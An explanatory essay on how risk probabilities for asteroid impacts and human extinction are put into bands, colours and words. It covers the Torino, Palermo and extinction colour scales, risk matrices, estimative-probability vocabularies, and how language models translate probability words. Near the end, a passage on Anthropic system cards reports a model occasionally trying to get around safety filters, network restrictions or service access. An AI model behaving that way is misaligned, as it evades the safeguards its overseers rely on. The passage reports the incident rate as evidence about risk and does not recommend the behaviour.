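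Morris describes a precautionary argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. A commenter thought people mostly make the opposite mistake, saying 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If so, the rule would correct for an error that people rarely make.

The reply to the critics justifies asking for numbers, but not relying on a single one. Extinction risk estimates of 5% and 1 in 15 million both came from the same group of graduates. A programme that cut the risk by a tenth would save, on average, 40 million of the eight billion people alive today if the risk is 5%, but only about 53 if it is 1 in 15 million. A government could justify a very large budget for the programme using the first estimate, but hardly any using the second.

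## Colour codes and numbered bands

A single percentage is hard to defend when estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of thousands. A band, a range of probabilities that share one colour, number or word, is easier to defend because someone who can't choose between 2% and 5% can choose a band that contains both. Astronomers have rated asteroids this way for decades. They can calculate the chance of a collision from an asteroid's orbit, so their scales show how bands work when the input probabilities are good. A later scale applies bands to human extinction, where the input probabilities are much less reliable.

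### The Torino and Palermo scales

The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999, mainly to help astronomers inform the public. It combines the probability of a collision with the damage it would do. CNEOS, NASA's centre for the study of near-Earth objects, describes the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much harm |
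| 1 | Green | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | A somewhat close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5 to 7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
| 8 to 10 | Red | Certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

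Some of these bands are very wide. Level 3 starts at a 1% chance of collision, and the next level for local destruction is 8, where a collision is certain. By these descriptions, a small asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and one with a 90% chance would both be at level 3.

The Torino scale covers impacts within the next 100 years, but the level doesn't depend on the impact's date within that period. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) point out in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* that an impact in 90 days gets the same level as one in 90 years, so readers need the date too. They also note that an integer scale can hide large differences within a level and exaggerate tiny ones at the boundary between levels. But they don't consider the scale a failure, and think its simplicity makes it more effective with the public.

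For specialists, they proposed what became the Palermo scale. It compares a possible impact with the background risk, meaning the average risk from all objects of the same size or larger over the years until the date in question:

PS = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons of TNT. The background rate f is the yearly rate of impacts with at least that energy.

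Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years with an energy of 100 megatons. The background rate is 0.03 × 100^(−0.8), or 0.00075 a year, which comes to 0.015 over 20 years. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.015 gives 0.0066, whose logarithm is about −2.2. The impact is therefore less than 1% as likely as a random one of at least the same energy in the same period. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, values below −2 indicate no likely consequences, values from −2 to 0 merit careful monitoring, and positive values generally justify some concern.

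A Palermo value can be converted exactly to a probability with P = 10^PS × f × T, but only if the impact energy and date are known. The value that means a 1 in 10,000 chance for the 100-megaton asteroid in the example would mean a 1 in 251 chance for a one-megaton object 20 years away. If the probability stays the same, the value rises as the date approaches. The 100-megaton asteroid would rate −1.2 if it still had a 1 in 10,000 chance with two years left.

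Even an impact that is certain to happen can get a negative value. A one-megaton object that is sure to hit in 100 years rates −0.5, because the formula assumes an average of three random impacts of at least that energy in the meantime. This makes sense for astronomers who want to know whether an object stands out from the background, but it would badly mislead a reader who took the value as a measure of probability.

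### The rise and fall of asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres wide, and some of its possible orbits led to an impact with Earth on 22 December 2032. It reached Torino level 1 within days. In late January its estimated probability of impact crossed the 1% threshold, and it became the first asteroid above level 2 since Apophis two decades earlier, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). Apophis was at level 4, the highest rating so far, for part of one week in 2004.

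The figures for 2025 come from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), issued by the International Asteroid Warning Network, and from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025):

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
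| 23 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The level stayed at 3 while the probability more than doubled and then halved. The level then fell by two overnight. Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, explained in Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* that an object of this size is rated level 0 when the probability is below 1 in 1,000.

A sound calculation of this kind can give a probability that rises to 3.1% and then falls to almost nothing. Suppose that the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it and every position equally likely. The chance of a collision is 1%. New observations then rule out two thirds of the line. If the Earth lies on the remaining third, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If the next observations leave the Earth off the line, the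 chance drops to zero. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood. The agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8%.

The 3.1% figure also meant that the asteroid had a 96.9% chance of missing, so its miss is no evidence of a mistake. The miss doesn't establish that the figure was right either, because that would take a calibration check on many asteroids. The Torino wording for level 3 already says that new observations will most likely lower the level to 0. Rayl (2005) reported that Binzel emphasised this point when he revised the scale in 2005.

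The February peak looks less alarming on the Palermo scale. The asteroid's mass was uncertain, but assuming an impact energy of eight megatons, a 3.1% chance of impact with 7.8 years to go rates about −0.2. This is slightly below the background risk, even though the impact probability was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger.

The Torino scale covers only impacts on the Earth, so it did not reflect the asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon. That chance rose to 4.3% after the Earth was known to be safe, which was higher than the peak for the Earth. *2024 YR4* (Deen and Lam, 2026) cites an analysis suggesting that debris from a lunar impact could have been hazardous to the Earth. NASA ruled out a lunar impact after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. *NASA rules out chance of lunar asteroid impact in 2032* (Feller,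 2026) reports the agency's explanation that the asteroid's orbit had not shifted, and that astronomers had a better idea of where it would be.

### Six colours for human extinction

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, took the Torino scale as their model for a scale that covers every cause of extinction. The journal *Futures* published the final version in 2018. Each colour corresponds to a range for the probability of human extinction in the next 100 years. It also corresponds to one of six levels of preventive action, which the authors took from earlier work by Bruce Tonn and a colleague:

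| Colour | Chance in the next 100 years | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | "Imminent" | Extreme war footing, with the economy organised around preventing extinction | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | Loss of control over AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the one that built the first atomic bombs | Full-scale nuclear war |
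| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and public investment | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and similar programmes | Asteroid impact |
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |

The paper provides several of the definitions that a conversion needs. It uses a rolling window of 100 years and counts people who live on as computer emulations of their brains as survivors, so uploading everybody would not be extinction. The probabilities in a second table, which extends the scale to smaller and larger disasters, assume that nobody acts to prevent the catastrophe and that no other catastrophe happens first. A colour applies to a whole class of dangers, such as all asteroids known and unknown, so a single object like 2024 YR4 would not get its own colour.

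The colours don't mean the same as on the Torino scale, where red means an asteroid is certain to hit, even if the effects would be only local. Red for extinction starts at a probability of 10%. The verbal labels also make the event somewhat unclear, because they describe red as a high risk of "existential" catastrophe and orange as a serious risk of "global" catastrophe, while the probability column is for extinction.

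#### The case for wide bands

Most of the bands span two orders of magnitude, so the top of each is 100 times the bottom. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that nobody can estimate most of these risks more precisely than to an order of magnitude. Their example of meaningless precision is a survey that put the probability of human extinction this century at 19%. They also argue that the exact figure rarely affects what people should do. The red band covers only one order of magnitude, because the most serious risks need finer distinctions.

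A simple calculation supports wider bands. If true probabilities are spread evenly over the bands on a logarithmic scale and every estimate is three times too high, 48% of estimates land in the wrong band when each band spans one order of magnitude, compared with 24% when each spans two. However, a mistake at a boundary has larger consequences when bands are wider, because the next band calls for a very different response.

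Even a range of two orders of magnitude is sometimes too narrow to cover the uncertainty in an estimate. The paper cites the risk analyst John Garrick's estimate for asteroid impacts that kill at least 10,000 people in the contiguous United States. With 90% confidence, he put their frequency between once in 1,900 years and once in 520,000 years. Over a century, this is a chance of between 5% and 0.02%, which would be orange at the high end and yellow at the low end. Such a disaster is far short of extinction, and asteroid impacts are the kind of danger with the best data.

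### Why a colour does not give a probability

A reader cannot assume that a risk coded orange falls within the orange band of 0.1 to 10%, because Turchin and Denkenberger also let users choose a colour when the probability is completely unknown, and move a risk up or down for other reasons, such as how preventable it is.

AI is their main example of an unknown probability. They suggest that experts could agree to call it red because the danger is very significant, even though it is hard to put a number on. But their second table lists AI at 1 to 10%, which is orange on the scale for extinction. The colour may be higher because they think AI could destroy all life on Earth, which is worse than human extinction alone. A reader who takes red to mean "at least 10%" would still get a higher figure than their table gives.

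The same problem occurs with particle accelerators, at the other end of the scale. The authors put the chance that an experiment destroys the universe far below 1 in 100 million, which is white. They raise the rating to green because future accelerators will be more powerful and because the damage could extend to other civilisations. Green begins at 1 in 10 million, more than ten times their estimate. A careful reader can undo the adjustment using the paper's explanation, but not from the green label alone.

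The authors also suggest that a risk may need to move up one colour if preventive work has to happen within roughly five years. An orange risk might therefore be an ordinary orange one, with a probability of 0.1 to 10%, or a yellow one, at 0.001 to 0.1%, that somebody has raised for urgency. Without knowing which, a reader can say only that the probability lies between 0.001% and 10%, a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 for the orange band itself.

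Purple has no assigned probability. "Imminent" describes when a catastrophe could begin, so it is compatible with a 5% or a 50% chance of one next week. President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis, between one in three and even, would fall within the red band, although it covered a matter of days and concerned war, not extinction. The authors reserve purple for extreme urgency, but also write that AI would be purple if we could be sure that it would arrive in the next 100 years and would probably be harmful. In that usage, purple could mean a very probable catastrophe decades away.

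Publishing the adjustments would solve much of this. A label could read "orange: yellow by probability, raised one step because prevention must begin within five years". Readers could then take the probability from the yellow band and the priority from the orange label. If nobody has estimated a risk's probability, its label should be marked "probability not estimated", because no rule can convert that colour into a probability.

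#### Colours for disasters that leave survivors

Extending the scale to smaller disasters creates another ambiguity. Turchin and Denkenberger define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a billion people, or around 10% of the population, and assume that any such event has at least a 1% chance of leading to extinction. They estimate a 10% chance that the collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe.

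They cite a risk of about 1% a year that the world loses a tenth of its food production, and colour it orange. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one such shortfall over a century is 63%. If every shortfall became a global catastrophe, and 1% of those led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 0.6%, which is within the orange band of 0.1 to 10%. But a government planner might easily read the band as the chance of the shortfall itself, which would be far too low.

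### The boundary at 10%

Turchin and Denkenberger's scale colours an extinction risk of 5% orange, which calls for a huge research project, and one of 25% red, which calls for rationing and population control. Yet they also write that an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact would need nearly the same preventive action as one with a 25% chance, to show that the exact probability often doesn't matter. The scale gives risks of 0.2% and 9% the same colour and action, although the second is 45 times the first.

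The remark was about a single asteroid, which somebody would have to deflect in either case. Any set of bands also has boundaries, and moving this one to 30% would just put 25% and 35% in different bands. The difficulty comes from prescribing such different actions on either side of a boundary when nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of ten. A scale could avoid this by allowing a label such as "orange to red" when the range of uncertainty crosses the boundary, and by letting governments decide on actions separately.

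Risk estimates can be very uncertain, as they are for nuclear war. The paper cites a 2013 study by Anthony Barrett and colleagues that put the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.02% to 7% a year. At a constant hazard rate, the low end gives 2% over a century and the high end gives 99.9%. If read directly on the colour scale, 2% would be orange and 99.9% would be close to the top of red.

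Neither figure is a probability of extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger put the probability that a war causes a nuclear winter and the collapse of civilisation this century at 10%, to the nearest order of magnitude, which is exactly on the boundary between orange and red. They assume that a tenth of such collapses would become existential catastrophes, which would give a probability of 1%, in the middle of orange.

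The paper also quotes a much lower estimate from Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter. He put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the same 10% by his figures gives 0.001 to 0.0001%, which is green or on the border with yellow. Part of the gap arises because the 1% is for existential catastrophe and Oman's figures are for extinction. Even so, the earlier calculation would lead a planner to recommend an enormous project, while the one using Oman's figures would lead to minor tax incentives.

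### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or score that people use to decide which risks deserve attention first. The Torino scale and Turchin and Denkenberger's second table both work this way. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised such grids because they can give very different risks the same rating and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

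In this invented example, likelihood and severity each have low, medium and high bands, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Medium likelihood runs from 1 to 10%, and medium severity runs from 10 million to one billion deaths. Each cell's score is its likelihood number multiplied by its severity number.

| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | 11 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | 121,000 |
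| B | 9% | 900 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | 81 million |
| C | 11% | 11 million | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.2 million |

A and B get the same score, though B's expected death toll is 669 times as high. C gets a higher score than B because its probability is just above a boundary, though B's expected death toll is 67 times as high as C's. A government that used the scores to set priorities would deal with C first.

The Torino scale can also rank a smaller hazard above a larger one. Chesley and colleagues measure the hazard of a possible impact by its expected energy, which is its probability multiplied by its energy. A five-megaton impact that is certain to happen and has local effects is at level 8, with an expected energy of five megatons. A 10% chance of a million-megaton impact, if that is enough to cause a global catastrophe, has an expected energy of 100,000 megatons but can't be above level 7.

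Defenders of the Torino scale can reply that the smaller impact deserves the higher level because it is certain, so people in its path have to leave. Expected loss is not the only reasonable basis for a ranking. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the Torino scale was meant for the public, while professionals and decision-makers have the underlying data. This answers Cox only if decision-makers use the data, because the reversals will affect budgets that are set by colour.

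Better design also limits ranking errors. Suppose that every likelihood and severity band in a matrix spans a factor of ten, and that each step up in either adds one point to the score. Two risks with the same score can then differ by a factor of up to 100 in expected loss. If one scores a point higher than the other, its expected loss may still be lower, but by no more than a factor of ten. If it scores two or more points higher, the ranking is always correct. Such a matrix can separate very different risks but can't rank similar ones. These guarantees don't hold for open-ended bands such as "more than a billion deaths", or when a risk is placed in the wrong band.

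### A register with stated bands and windows

National risk registers list the emergencies that a government plans for. The United Kingdom's 2023 *National Risk Register* scores likelihood from 1 to 5, with a percentage range for each score: below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. These percentages are the probability that a risk's "reasonable worst-case scenario" occurs within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism.

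Readers can convert these scores into probabilities. A flood with a score of 4 has a 5 to 25% chance of reaching its worst-case scenario within five years, or about 1 to 6% a year at a constant rate. A terrorist attack with a score of 4 has the same chance within two years, or about 3 to 13% a year. The yearly risk is therefore about two and a half times as high for the attack, which a reader would miss by overlooking the different time windows.

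The middle bands each span a factor of five, compared with a factor of 100 for most of the extinction scale. Governments have records of floods, heatwaves and power cuts, so finer distinctions are easier to justify. One band in the register runs from 5% to 25%.

The register would be of little use for ranking extinction risks. A 0.2% chance in five years is about 4% over a century at a constant rate, so the register's lowest score would cover the white, green and yellow bands of Turchin and Denkenberger's scale and part of orange. An extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would get the same score in the register as one of 1 in a billion. Turchin and Denkenberger's scale would give these two risks different colours, provided that nobody had adjusted the colours.

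## Words for probability

A word such as "unlikely" also covers a band of probabilities. The UK register prints the percentages its scores stand for, but most people who call a disaster unlikely give no range, so readers have to guess it. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to remove the guesswork by publishing lists that assign percentages to words.

### A "serious possibility" of attack

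In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days after it appeared, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

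Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about a 20% chance to about 80%. This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department had. The board had issued 29 estimates in about five months, and he wondered whether its members had only ever agreed on the wording. The attack never came, but a single outcome can't show whose odds were best.

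With Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, Kent set out to tie words to odds. They began with 11 phrases and attached a number to each, but soon saw that their evidence was too poor for such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and needed only five phrases:

| Phrase | Chance | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | 87–99% |
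| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | 2–12% |

Kent and Foster left the word "possible" out of the table and reserved it for important events whose odds nobody can estimate. They also banned adjectives before "possibility". Under these rules, "serious possibility" is a contradiction, because "possibility" means that the odds can't be estimated and "serious" suggests that they are high.

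The chart never became official. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he calls the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision and wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for their flavour. Kent admits that they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and won't notice a carefully chosen word.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Kent's contemporary Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. The problem continued after Kent. In a thesis on 58 years of US estimates, Kesselman (2008) found no consistent vocabulary. The most common expression by far was "will", used more than 700 times, although it expresses a certainty that analysts never have.

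### The official lists

The analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203, now list seven levels of probability. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", also with seven levels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has its own terms, and the table shows the seven main ones.

| US intelligence | UK yardstick | IPCC |
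|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
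| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

The lists use different words for the same probability. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The British yardstick has gaps between its levels, which keeps analysts from arguing over one percentage point but leaves no term for a 7% risk. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so everything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". A reader who meets the word "unlikely" therefore needs to know which list, if any, the writer was using.

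### How people read the words

David Budescu and colleagues have tested the IPCC's probability terms by giving people sentences from its reports and asking what probability each sentence conveyed. Their largest study, published in 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers nearly everywhere gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each term, the answers moved closer to the official meaning and people distinguished better between the terms.

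In *Verbal probabilities*, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested whether it matters where readers see the numerical ranges for probability terms. They showed 924 people statements that used the US intelligence terms. Some participants saw the range in brackets after each term, some could hover over the term to see it, some could click through to the full table, and the rest got no numbers. On average, 32% of answers matched the official range without numbers, compared with 66% when the range was in brackets. Hovering and clicking brought no substantial improvement over having no numbers. These results suggest that printing Kent's chart inside the back cover of every estimate, as some of his supporters had wanted, would have done little good.

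Even in the best format, a third of the answers fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some participants may have skipped the brackets. Others may have read the range, disagreed with it, and answered with their own view of the event instead of the writer's.

#### Words and numbers in a decision

Misreading a word matters most if it changes what people do. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, tested this with lottery tickets. Each of their 200 British participants drew one ticket from each of five urns and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A winning ticket paid £2. The researchers described the chance of winning to 149 participants in IPCC terms and to the other 51 in percentages. Afterwards they asked the first group what the terms meant:

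| Term | IPCC range | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 10.3% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 26.5% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 47.3% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 70% | 69.5% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 91.7% |

The terms in the middle worked well on average. For the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", the median answer was 5%, so at least half the readers put it at no less than five times its official maximum, and one put it at 95%.

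Participants who were told a ticket was "likely" to win asked for 140 pence on average, compared with 154 pence among those who were told 75%. Misreading doesn't explain the difference, because the gap was about 23 pence when Bodenberger and Thommes compared people of similar age and the same sex, and kept only those who had translated "likely" as roughly 75%. They attribute it to a dislike of ambiguity, since somebody who guesses 75% still can't be sure the guess is right. The evidence is modest. With everybody included, the difference could have arisen by chance about one time in 13.

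In this experiment, people overvalued the smallest chance about as much when they had the exact number as when they had a phrase, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace words with numbers. Participants asked for 76 pence for a ticket that was "exceptionally unlikely" to win and 75 pence for one with a 1% chance, although such a ticket is worth 2 pence on average. The design may partly explain these prices, because each urn held ten tickets and a person who pictured one winner among them would have thought of a 10% chance. But even a 10% chance would make the ticket worth only 20 pence.

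### Why the lists fail for extinction

These lists were designed with wars, rainfall and sea levels in mind, and most of their words describe chances between 5 and 95%. Most estimates of extinction risk are near or below the bottom of that range. Kent's lowest range goes down only to 2%, and the American one to 1%. The British and IPCC lists go down to zero, but each puts all the lowest probabilities into a single category. On the British yardstick, a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance are both "remote". For an event that would kill eight billion people, the first means 80 million expected deaths and the second means 8,000.

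Putting the eight median extinction forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament (four from experts and four from superforecasters) into words hides large differences between them. In British terms, seven of them, ranging from 0.004% to 3%, become a "remote chance". The eighth, the experts' 6% for all causes, falls into the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely". In IPCC terms, all four superforecaster medians are "exceptionally unlikely", so their natural risk and AI risk would look the same, although the AI figure is 95 times the natural one.

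Adding more phrases for very low probabilities would not help much. If half of readers already take "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5% or higher, readers would probably take a new phrase for 1 in 10,000 to mean a few percent too. Turchin and Denkenberger's colour bands go down to 1 in 10 million, but this works only because each colour has a printed number with it.

#### Windows and chains of events

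A phrase such as "a very unlikely catastrophe" is also ambiguous unless the writer states the period it covers. On the American list, an event with a 5% chance each year is "very unlikely" in any given year. If that rate stays constant, the event has a 99% chance of happening within a century, which makes it "almost certain" over that period.

Readers can't multiply words as they can numbers, either. If a catastrophe needs four steps and each is "unlikely" in the American sense, given the steps before it, the probability of all four is anywhere from 0.16% to 4.1%, which is a 26-fold range. Kent noticed a small version of the problem in the phrase "we believe it likely". On his chart "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75%, so a literal reader would multiply them and get 56%. He thought readers should ignore "we believe", which most writers add only out of modesty.

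#### How the event changes the word

Readers interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. Henrion and Druzdzei (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, point out that "unlikely" may mean a different probability for an allergic reaction to an antibiotic than for death during an operation, and that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean very different things by "uncommon". The software they built to explain probabilities could therefore use a different table of words for each event.

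Experiments have separated two causes of these shifts. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found in 1986 that people read the same word as a higher probability when it describes an event they expect to be common. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also read a word as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe.

Human extinction has never happened, which should lower the probability that readers attach to "unlikely", but it would also be extremely severe, which should raise it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger, so findings about how people read "unlikely" in weather forecasts or climate reports can't be applied to statements about extinction.

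Kent's chart lets an analyst call an event with a 30% chance "improbable", but he warned that, for an important event, this would sound much more dismissive than the analyst intended. Some phrases draw attention to the chance that an event will happen, and others to the chance that it won't. "There is a small chance that everybody will die" and "it is very unlikely that everybody will die" could describe the same probability, yet the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Percentages tend to sound more like the warning. Teigen and Brun, whose experiments Bodenberger and Thommes summarise, found that people often take even a low percentage as a sign that the event may happen.

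### How language models use the words

Many people now read risk statements that a language model has written or summarised, so it matters whether models use these words as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other most about "possible", which some take to mean almost no chance and others about an even chance.

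Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. Petridis and colleagues argue that if a model writes that side effects are unlikely, a human reader will think of a lower probability than the model would assign to the word. They found weak evidence that this gap is larger for negative words than for positive ones such as "likely".

They then checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and in a separate query asked what number that word stands for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 percentage points on average. Four of the smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, worse than if they had answered 50 every time. For one of these, Mistral-7B, the researchers couldn't distinguish the results from chance.

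In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well models turn probabilities into words, which matters more than the reverse when a model writes a report. They gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, for events ranging from catastrophic floods to sightings of the northern lights, and had them choose among seven terms like the IPCC's. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether stronger words went with higher probabilities, with a deduction for words that a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always chose the same word for the same input. The next best model scored 0.78, and most of the others scored considerably lower. Telling the models the most likely value, so they didn't have to work it out from the list, didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the word.

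The two studies point to opposite errors. Petridis and colleagues expect readers to come away with too low a probability, because models attach higher numbers to the words than readers do. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models choose words that are too strong for the number, which would leave readers with too high a probability. The second result is better evidence about what models write, because the first depends on models translating between words and numbers the same way in both directions, and the round trips show that many don't. GPT-5.4's tendency to overstate was close to zero.

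Neither study covers the probabilities that matter for extinction. Petridis and colleagues used whole numbers from 0 to 100, so they tested nothing between zero and 1%, and the lowest typical value in the other study was 5%. A model summarising a technical report could turn "1 in 10,000" into "very unlikely", which is correct by the IPCC's list. A second model asked to turn that phrase back into a number would probably give a few percent. Copying the original figure into the summary avoids both conversions.

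### "Very low" in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rates overall alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview", a model from earlier in the year. Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

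Anthropic's rating concerns "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by its models substantially enable. Anthropic doesn't set a threshold for the harm or say whether it has to be a catastrophe. Elsewhere in the card, it describes the underlying threat as actions that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. This is a different event, and it can happen without a catastrophe following. In the section on alignment risk, Anthropic gives no percentage or time window for the rating and doesn't explain why it uses words rather than numbers.

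The same phrase also covers different levels of risk. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Opus 4.6 came out before Mythos Preview, so by the company's own comparison its alignment risk was lower than that of Opus 5, which is also called "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again describes the risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A company could report a higher risk in each of a long series of cards and still call it "very low" every time.

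The comparisons are more informative than the adjective, and the evidence supports them better. Anthropic bases the rating for Opus 5 largely on its finding that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time, and shows no new worrying tendencies. Tests of this kind can support the claim that Opus 5 is no riskier than Fable 5, but they can't provide a starting probability. The Doomsday Clock's yearly assessment of whether things have got better or worse can't provide one either.

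The card for Opus 5 gives a frequency of small incidents that a hurried reader might mistake for the missing probability. During internal use, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored involved the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, trying to get into a service illegitimately. A million outputs at just under that rate would include nearly 100 such incidents, which Anthropic does not regard as a significant risk. To calculate the chance of serious harm from this frequency, we would also need to know how often such an incident leads to serious harm.

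Readers can't borrow a number from the official lists either. "Very low" is on none of them. If somebody treats it as "very unlikely", the American list gives 5 to 20%, the IPCC's gives anything up to 10%, and Anthropic may have had something far smaller in mind. Even a very wide range would tell readers more, for example "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 that our models' misaligned actions cause a million deaths by 2030". (These numbers are invented.)

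### The case for words

According to research that Bodenberger and Thommes review, writers prefer to express probabilities in words, although readers prefer numbers. Writers like vague words partly because these protect their credibility when a forecast goes wrong, which gives readers a reason to distrust words. But writers also have better arguments for using words, the strongest being that a number can imply more knowledge than anyone has.

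*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, 2018) tests whether rounding forecasts makes them less accurate, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. The researchers rounded each numerical forecast into categories that correspond to common verbal expressions, including those recommended to US analysts, and scored the results against what had happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the fine detail in these political forecasts was not just noise. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

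The result can't be transferred to extinction, where there are no outcomes to score. Even if there were, rounding such small probabilities would barely change the tournament's accuracy score. The score is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so rounding a true 30% chance to 40% worsens it by 0.01 on average, while rounding a true 1 in a million up to 1% worsens it by 0.0001. Yet the second error multiplies the expected deaths by 10,000.

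The objection that numbers give false precision is also more plausible for extinction than for elections and border disputes. One group of graduates had no stable percentage to report, since their median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked in another way. Using a word instead doesn't solve this, because "very unlikely" sounds equally certain whether the author is confident of 5% or can't choose between 5% and 1 in a million. A range such as "somewhere between 1 in a million and 5%" makes the uncertainty clear. Where nobody can give even a range, Kent's unmodified "possible" would be more honest than "very low".

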